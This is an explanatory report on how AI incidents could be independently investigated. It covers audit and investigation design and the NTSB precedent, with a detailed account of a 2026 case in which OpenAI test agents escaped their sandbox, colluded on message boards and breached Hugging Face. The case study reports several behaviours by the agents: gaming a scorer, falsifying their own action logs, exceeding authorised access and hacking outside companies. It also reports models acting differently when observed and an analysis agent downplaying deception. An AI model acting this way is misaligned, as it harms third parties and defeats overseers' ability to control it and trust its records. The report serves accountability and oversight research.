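# Independent investigative bodies for AI developers and governments: powers, precedents and proposals

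## What an independent investigative body is and what powers it needs

An independent investigative body is an outside institution that gathers evidence about an organisation and reports whether that organisation followed its rules, or what went wrong. Examples include air accident investigators, ombudsmen and weapons inspectors. Some are standing bodies, which have their own staff and budget before any particular case arises. One is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and determines the probable cause, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Others are created for a single event and dissolve once they have reported.

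The question of who should investigate AI became practical in 2026, when AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and computer systems, broke out of test environments and into the computers of outside companies. In the most famous case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, supported a bill to license private verifiers and argued that the public knew of the summer's failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. This slightly overstates the point, since GovAI, an AI governance think tank, reports in its policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators also brought incidents to light. Some of the incidents led to investigations,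 but GovAI describes these as limited and voluntary, and says they left important questions unanswered.

### Neighbouring institutions

Several existing institutions do part of this work. A regulator applies rules and penalises those who break them. It may have strong powers of inquiry, but it looks for breaches of the rules it administers, and when a product it approved fails, its own conduct also needs investigating. A witness told a US congressional hearing that the Federal Trade Commission could already investigate AI products for deceptive trade practices, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). That power would be of limited use for investigating an event in which nobody deceived a customer.

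A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person or company committed a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, requires specific intent to access a computer without authorisation. CyberScoop notes that in many of the reported cases, no human had asked the AI agent to break in. A prosecutor could drop such a case for good legal reasons and leave the cause of the break-in unknown.

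Parliamentary inquiries can summon witnesses and attract attention, but their agendas change with elections. At a hearing on 2 December 2026, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee promised to investigate AI companies from January, while a Republican member wanted to know first where existing laws fell short.

A company's internal review has the best access to evidence but is the least credible kind of investigation. Freedman and Hadfield recount that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. An outsider without those records could hardly have discovered this, but Anthropic also decided what to search for and how much to disclose.

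A testing laboratory measures what a model can do, or how it behaves under set conditions. It may show that a model can escape from a sandbox, a closed test environment, but it cannot find out who misconfigured the sandbox or who knew. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the committee that people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and he traced the incidents to those decisions. If he is right, testing only the model will miss much of why the incidents happened.

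### Audits and investigations

An audit is a planned, usually recurring check of an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria. An investigation is a response to a particular event or suspicion, meant to establish what happened and why.

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, states how much computing power it used to train a model and promises to protect the model's files in a certain way. A yearly visit to check the figure and inspect the protection is an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a training-compute figure as an example of a claim to verify.

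An investigation could examine an incident such as the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and that the police heard about the incident in early October. An investigator would try to find out how the model reached a live police site, what its instructions were, and why nobody at the company noticed for two months. An annual audit that covered only released products would not have examined any of this.

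Audits and investigations overlap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to carry out extra reviews after serious incidents, as well as periodic ones. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit supports. At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically and organisationally feasible. Ruling out deception matters even more in investigations, because a company that has just had an accident has a stronger motive to conceal something than one facing a routine check.

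### Eight questions for comparing investigative bodies

Investigators get evidence either through compulsory powers or by consent. Compulsory powers are legal powers to demand documents, testimony, entry or system access, with penalties for refusal. When access is by consent, the party being examined sets the terms and can limit or withdraw access. How investigators get access is one of eight points on which bodies in very different fields can be compared.

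| Question | What it covers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The legal or contractual text that sets what the body may examine and for what purpose | A mandate limited to released products leaves out a model that breaks into another company during internal testing. |
| Trigger | The event, complaint, report or decision that opens an inquiry | If only the developer's own report can open an inquiry, a developer that keeps quiet never faces one. |
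| Access | The documents, systems and people that investigators can reach | A company that grants access by consent can withdraw it when the questions become awkward. |
| Preservation of evidence | Who must keep which records, and for how long | The company's routine deletion wipes the logs before investigators arrive. |
| Standard of proof | How sure the body must be before it states a finding, its conclusion on the facts or on compliance | Too high a standard yields no findings, and too low a one yields findings that the company can brush aside. |
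| Publication | Who decides what the public may read | The examined party removes the damaging passages and calls them confidential. |
| Consequences | What the examined party must do after a finding | The company thanks the body for its recommendations and changes nothing. |
| Independence | Who appoints and removes the head, and who sets the budget | A minister who dislikes one report can replace its author or cut the money for the next. |

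In AI, the trigger depends on how a law defines an incident, and this has already caused problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. The European Union's AI Act obliges companies to report a "serious incident", but only when harm has occurred, so near misses are excluded. The harm must be one of the following: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, goes somewhat further. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Even so, according to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging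 Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The widest definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), US federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA that uses the current administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. Its term "control incident" covers any case where an agent, without being told to, does something significant that undermines its operator's limits, even if nobody outside is affected. The guidance also defines near misses, but it is voluntary, so it creates no duty to report. GovAI recommends that mandatory regimes cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that sufficiently serious cases lead to an independent investigation.

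A developer can report only the incidents it has noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of cases. This supports letting complaints from users, staff and affected third parties trigger an inquiry too.

Evidence has to be preserved before anyone knows there will be an inquiry. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical records (what users asked, what the agent did, which permissions it had) from organisational ones, such as risk assessments, approvals and the ways staff could raise concerns. Investigators need the technical records to reconstruct the event and the organisational ones to learn whether a management decision contributed to it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that developers should keep a change log for each new version of a model, since a recent update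 may have introduced the fault. Hoefer reports that the federal guidance asks for tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. But practice is still unsettled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US standards agency, lists evidence collection among the areas for future work.

People may be less candid with investigators if what they say could be published or used against them. A frank account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, helps other developers avoid the same accident, but Hoefer points out that it could be just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, companies are often best placed to explain a failure but do not share what they know because they fear liability. GovAI proposes trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give some legal protection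 to those who report early and candidly. Too much protection would leave victims without a remedy, so any such arrangement has to specify what the reports may be used for.

At the other extreme, a finding may have no effect. The AI Act gives a scientific panel of independent experts a role in supervising general-purpose models. It can raise concerns, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that the panel has no independent power to compel access or require action on its findings.

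For independence, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a friendly one, and observe a cooling-off period when they move between audit and industry jobs. These rules deal with money and careers. Familiarity is harder to regulate. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, calls a desk for auditors among the company's own staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in an article by Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

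### Why outsiders find AI hard to examine

Investigators can seal off the site and wreckage of a plane crash, but after an AI incident nearly all the evidence is on the developer's systems: the model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), the training data, the logs and the staff's internal messages. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) examines an incident in which one firm has deployed a model that another company built. Full access would include the weights, the training data and the training process. The deploying firm can collect its own logs, users' prompts and records of the tools the system called, but it does not have the model. The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm provides. It has to request the rest, and companies can refuse if it has no compulsory powers.

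Much of this material is also confidential, often for good reason. Weights are valuable, and a thief could copy them. A detailed description of a model's safeguards can help someone defeat them, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of chemical, biological and nuclear threats for this reason. Publishing everything is therefore not a substitute for an investigator who can read secret material and report on it publicly.

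Investigators also have to understand what the company hands over. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor can get as little done with a million documents as with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. He would also match each role on the development team with one on the audit team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. Few people outside the companies have that knowledge. Freedman and Hadfield write that most expertise in frontier AI safety is held within the developers.

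A model may behave differently when an investigator tests it. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who was asking. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, so an investigator who reruns an incident cannot be certain of seeing the behaviour that caused it.

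### Why governments need examining too

Governments buy AI, use it and sometimes control who else may have it. According to ExecutiveGov, the US government runs USAi, a platform meant to speed up federal agencies' adoption of generative AI. Officials elsewhere may rely on an algorithm to decide whom to investigate or whose benefits to stop, and the people affected cannot switch to another government as a customer can switch companies. Governments can also use export controls and similar rules to decide which customers a developer may serve.

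Investigators of governments face the same obstacles as investigators of companies, and some additional ones. A ministry can classify evidence that a company could only call a trade secret, and it may also pay the investigators. A body inside the government that examines only companies would leave the state's own conduct unexamined, and it might be reluctant to criticise a model that its own ministry had just bought. How investigators are appointed, removed and funded therefore deserves more attention here than in a private audit.

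### What exists in place of an AI investigator

No country appears to have a standing public body whose sole purpose is to investigate AI incidents. The evidence is strongest for the United States, where experts were calling for a new federal agency to investigate them in September 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026) and a cyber and AI review board was still only a bipartisan bill in mid-November (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). GovAI notes that the European Union's reporting rules do not require an independent external investigation. For the rest of the world, the claim is based on the lack of any known example.

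The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have some of the necessary expertise, and both mainly test models. The UK institute examines frontier models before release, in cooperation with the developers, and in 2024 the two institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes' tests found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is valuable, but the developers had agreed to submit those models.

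The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release and assess them afterwards, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. It has also assessed Chinese models and, under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, helps evaluate AI that federal agencies buy.

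The centre's official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It lists no power to demand documents, question staff or open an inquiry into an incident. The centre is also industry's primary point of contact within the government for testing, and is tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These duties would be hard to combine with investigating the same companies.

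## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI kept for internal research. An outside investigation followed because OpenAI agreed to it, and OpenAI set many of the terms.

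Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, in a campaign of more than 17,000 automated actions according to KQED. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own agents had carried out the attack, and a week later it added that they had also compromised accounts on other outside services. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had already detected and disrupted the attack by the time OpenAI contacted it. Two reports came out on 26 August: OpenAI's own technical report, and one by investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

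### Why no law clearly required a report

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report any of this. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the incident against three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial harm, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. It has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

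1. The model deceived its developer. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The investigators later found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, but mainly as part of an effort to fool an automated scoring program, and only rarely to deceive people.
2. This happened outside a test meant to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena consider this arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks and nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.
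3. The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. They think this is the hardest condition to satisfy, since a breach with no injuries is a long way from the mass casualties that the laws have in mind.

Arnold and Llerena object that the laws get the order wrong, because nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident points to greater danger, without the details a report is supposed to provide. The August findings support this objection, since the evidence on deception emerged only after weeks of work on OpenAI's internal records. Even a developer with a clear duty to report would have had to give the state little more than the date and a brief summary.

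Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report whenever an incident is likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks, for example because it was unexpected or exposed a security failure. The requirement would also cover models that a company uses only internally, like one of the two models in this case. Authorities would have investigative powers to get details they could not have known to ask for in advance. This would mean more reports, and Arnold and Llerena accept that the burden of reporting has to stay low. They suggest a simple notice at first, with a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency. They also point out that under a voluntary system, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent.

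### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

On 28 July METR published its ideas on how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and the next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the procedure in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood was on contract to it. They write that OpenAI brought them into its own investigation while that was still under way. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis and valued that use at roughly $400,000.

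The agreement listed seven questions. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test? What instructions did the agents have? What did they do, in what order, and what was their reasoning? Did they try to conceal their actions? Did they collaborate? The seventh question, included at OpenAI's request, was whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigation's scope was 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later.

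Everything else was out of scope, including:

- the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had begun in May
- the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July
- whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face
- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour
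- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

The investigators could therefore examine what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had been careless. Neil Chilson told Congress that human decisions about sandboxes and supervision caused the incident. If he is right, most of the cause was outside the investigators' mandate.

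Within their mandate, the investigators had considerable access. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate, and eventually about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. However, they could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not question or rerun the internal model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

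OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. Some of the others are paraphrased. To make up for this, the two sides agreed that the report would open with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to take the investigators' word for this, but the statement is still better than none, because the investigators had seen what was removed.

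### What the return visits changed

The two extra visits made a large difference to the evidence.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion | A first report, with questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | A sampling test that showed most of the relevant activity was missing |
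| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total, after a simpler and broader search | Confirmation that the records were nearly complete, and the discovery that agents had falsified some of them |

For the sampling test, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found the agent behind only three of these in their transcripts, and a more detailed search by OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It invited the investigators back to work on a fuller set, and they sent a detailed proposal for the data they would need. OpenAI replied the next day that it could supply most of the data.

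They ran the test again on the larger set and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely author. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the attack.

Comparing two sets of records that should match is useful for any investigator who has to rely on records chosen by the party under examination. It can show how much is missing from one set, even if the company supplied both. Here, the comparison would not have revealed anything outside the agreed dates, and the investigators could act on the result only because OpenAI was willing to hand over more. If OpenAI had not invited them back, the published findings would have rested on less than a third of the relevant activity.

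### What the investigators found

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the report, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the internal model.

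Many of the agents had been trying to solve tasks that a flaw in the test had made impossible. They looked for ways to cheat and shared what they learned. The investigators concluded that the agents mostly wanted information about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. In July, commentators had thought the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and some expressed ethical hesitation, but this very rarely stopped them. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

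Hugging Face could not have established any of this from its own systems, which recorded the attack but not the reasoning behind it. These findings are the best evidence of what the investigators achieved, but they depended on the agents writing their reasoning in readable text, which future agents may not do. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal cites safety researchers who fear that technical changes in GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, could make similar investigations harder (Blumenthal, 2026). According to the letter, OpenAI itself disclosed that the new model was "less monitorable".

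### Falsified records and an unreliable analyst

Agents had falsified some of the transcripts, a problem that air crash investigators do not usually face with flight recorders. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a more ambitious falsification would have been harder to spot, and they could not rule out that they had missed some. Their automated search for tampering had missed several cases that they knew about from other evidence.

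The copy of the message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. According to the company, agents had gained administrator rights on servers that ran the board by 19 July, and could probably have changed or deleted messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and judged it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the copy, though they had no transcripts from the days when the agents held those rights. An independent body with authority to secure evidence would want to make its own copy as soon as it learned of an incident and store it where the agents could not reach it.

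The three investigators also could not read all the material in six days. There were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. They handed most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand but wrote that in practice they had to defer substantially to the agents. They ran twelve automated searches over all the transcripts but lacked the time to read much of the analysis from three of them, including a search for attempts to evade security monitoring.

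GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. One agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and given the change an innocuous description. The analysis agent that summarised this did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the matter, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Other errors were more ordinary, such as an early chart that left out a large amount of data.

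The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that relying on OpenAI's own model could weaken the investigation. Using a different developer's model would have removed one conflict of interest, but would have required giving OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's system or running an open model on OpenAI's premises. An outside body with its own computers and models would have more choice. The investigators also depended on OpenAI for speed. The company raised their usage limit tenfold between the first and third visits, and lifted safety filters that had at first obstructed the analysis.

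### The dispute over the scope

Critics focused on what OpenAI had kept out of the investigation. According to Blumenthal, The New York Times reported that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week. The investigation formally covered two and a half weeks, but what the investigators actually examined was close to the single week the newspaper described. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists commentators' questions, including why the investigators had only six days on site and why OpenAI had not stopped the test when it discovered the message board.

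Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected in a letter to Altman that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for releasing the logs (Casar (2026)). Citing the published reports, he argued that the trouble had begun well before July. He wrote that agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and that the tests continued even though the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also complained about redactions, but his complaint concerned OpenAI's own report.

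OpenAI told the investigators that it chose 26 June as the start date because an agent first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date. The investigators could not check whether the 26 June access was the first, because that question was out of scope.

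The investigators were more positive than the critics. They wrote that OpenAI had been forthcoming, that the additional data had greatly strengthened their report, and that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. They also acknowledged that METR relies on good working relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an accident. Wijk and colleagues write that these concerns affected judgement calls while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. A body that could open an inquiry without an invitation would not have to consider whether a harsh report would reduce its future access.

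The return visits answered the objection that the investigators had too little data about the attack, but they did not cover the excluded subjects, and evidence soon appeared that these mattered. According to Blumenthal's letter, researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks to communicate. The same researchers said OpenAI seemed to have known about it by June. If so, whether there was a broader pattern was one of the most important questions to ask, and the agreement had left it out.

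OpenAI's technical report covers several of the excluded subjects, with chapters on the agents' activity in May and early July, the attack against the company's own infrastructure, the company's response, and its plans for stronger network protections and closer monitoring. But METR and Redwood did not see this report before publication and had no mandate to verify it. For example, OpenAI maintains that the safeguards it uses for its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. This may well be true, but the outside investigators had agreed not to assess safeguards, so the public has only the company's account. Such reliance on the developer is typical of the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels.

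### Inquiries by Congress and the states

Politicians began asking questions before either report was out. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing by letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the attack in real time, and noted that safety filters on AI models can prevent defenders from using those models to analyse an attack. In early August, attorneys general joined a 15-state demand that OpenAI preserve its records (Knowles, 2026), to secure evidence before any state had opened a formal investigation.

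The best-documented exchange began on 10 August, when Rep. Casar led a letter asking for the logs and calling for congressional hearings and a full investigation, according to his office. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Casar said the reply revealed significant security errors but otherwise pointed to documents that were already public, including the METR and Redwood report. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe them or say how many there were. Casar called the response insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September.

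His list of unanswered questions shows how much the two August reports had left open. He wanted to know:

- how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and how often an internal model had exceeded its authority in the past year
- whether someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as press reports had suggested
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety policy, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began
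- whether the company had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident
- what had become of the credentials and data that the agents took.

Most of these questions concern management rather than models. The company could answer several of them from its internal records in a few days, but a member of Congress writing on his own authority cannot compel it to.

Blumenthal's letter of 9 September dealt more directly with the independence of the outside investigation. He asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information they requested, why it had limited the period, and whether the two organisations had seen complete logs for the whole operation. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. He set a deadline of 24 September for answers.

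Hawley's inquiry has more institutional weight, because he chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management and opened it as a formal investigation. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he asked Altman to answer 16 questions by 1 October and requested a wide range of documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies. He called the company's handling of the test "reckless", particularly its failure to act more drastically once researchers knew what the agents were doing. His inquiry also extends well beyond the incident, since CyberScoop quotes him as promising to examine allegations about the existential risk of new AI products, which company logs could not settle.

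The day Hawley's investigation became public, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans answered both senators by pointing to the company's "extensive investigation" and its published report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). No fuller reply to Hawley, and no hearing by his subcommittee, appears to have become public by early December 2026. A congressional committee can follow a request with a subpoena, but there is no sign that Hawley's has done so.

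Alabama went further than Congress when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on 24 August requiring OpenAI to hand over all potentially relevant documents, data and information. The state is investigating possible violations of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The coalition of states had earlier demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them safely.

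Unlike the letters from Congress, the subpoena is compulsory, and it is broad enough to reach the records that METR and Redwood never saw. The legal question is narrower, because Marshall has to connect an internal test and an attack on another company to the protection of Alabama's consumers. His office could obtain a full account of how OpenAI supervised its agents, conclude that no consumer law applied, and have no evident duty to publish what it had learned. No result of the subpoena appears to have become public by early December.

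## The US National Transportation Safety Board and proposals for an AI equivalent

People who want a public investigator for AI often cite the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It has subpoena power, which METR and Redwood lacked at OpenAI. It cannot punish anyone or write rules, and much of its design follows from that restriction.

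### From notification to final report

An investigation starts when the board learns of an accident and the managers for that mode of transport decide to launch one, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The board must investigate every civil aviation accident, but only significant accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and at sea. For a major accident, it sends a "Go Team" of specialists, who set up a command post near the site and hold a progress meeting every evening. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, and the board can subpoena what it needs, as Common Dreams reports.

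The board has only about 400 employees, and its web pages give its aviation caseload as either 1,200 or 2,000 a year. It could not handle either number alone, so it names outside organisations as "parties" to an investigation, typically the manufacturer, the operator and others with relevant technical knowledge. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, is automatically a party to aviation cases, and the board chooses the other parties.

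The parties' experts join groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, that document one aspect of the accident. Everyone in a group signs its field notes, and a member who disagrees with something writes the objection into them. The rules in NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* are strict:

- A party may not withhold any relevant information from the board.
- Lawyers, insurers and people representing claimants cannot take part.
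- Experts may not pass what they learn to colleagues outside the investigation without permission.
- Until the board adopts its final report, no party may comment publicly on the likely cause.

The parties take part in the fact-finding but not in the analysis. They check the factual reports for accuracy and may submit their own proposed findings, which the board puts in a public file. NTSB staff then analyze the evidence and draft the report. In major cases, the board's presidentially appointed members debate the draft at a public meeting where the parties cannot speak. The board aims to finish within 12 to 24 months.

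OpenAI had much more control over the METR and Redwood investigation than an aircraft manufacturer has over an NTSB investigation. A manufacturer can mark a document as commercially sensitive, but it cannot decide which weeks the board examines.

### Why the board cannot fine or regulate

Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the department's own agencies may have contributed to an accident the board is investigating. According to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, the FAA writes and enforces aviation rules, while the NTSB investigates and makes recommendations but cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to do anything. If the NTSB also wrote the rules, it would have to investigate itself whenever a rule failed.

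The NTSB does not assign blame. Its regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and federal law bars the use of any part of its accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Engineers therefore have less reason to treat investigators as opposing lawyers. The protection is limited, because litigants may eventually use factual information from an investigation. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove the cause themselves.

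The board does not investigate crimes. If an accident turns out to be a criminal act, the FBI or local police take the lead. An AI equivalent would need a clearer rule, since breaking into a company's computers is usually a crime, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

The board cannot enforce its recommendations, so it depends on persuasion. It publishes them, tracks how each recipient responds, and campaigns for the important ones. For years it has reported that recipients adopt roughly four in five. That is a high rate for non-binding advice, but the board calculates it itself and counts a small procedural change the same as a major new regulation.

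### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is probably the closest precedent for a public investigation of an AI accident.

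Uber gave the investigators the system's sensor readings, object classifications and planned actions, and video from inside and outside the car, for all 39 minutes the car had spent on public roads. Volvo's factory-fitted modules had separately recorded the car's speed and movement, and the investigators confirmed that the two sets of data matched. METR and Redwood had to improvise a comparable check using two sets of records that both came from OpenAI.

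The investigators could also check people's statements against records. The operator said that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that controlled the driving system. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it around the time of the crash. Records the police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show for the entire trip.

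From the system's data, the investigators reconstructed how it had interpreted the woman in the road:

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Straight on, in the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately nowhere and straight on in the next lane |
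| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Straight on, in the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It treated her as a new object each time, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. It was also not designed to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross.

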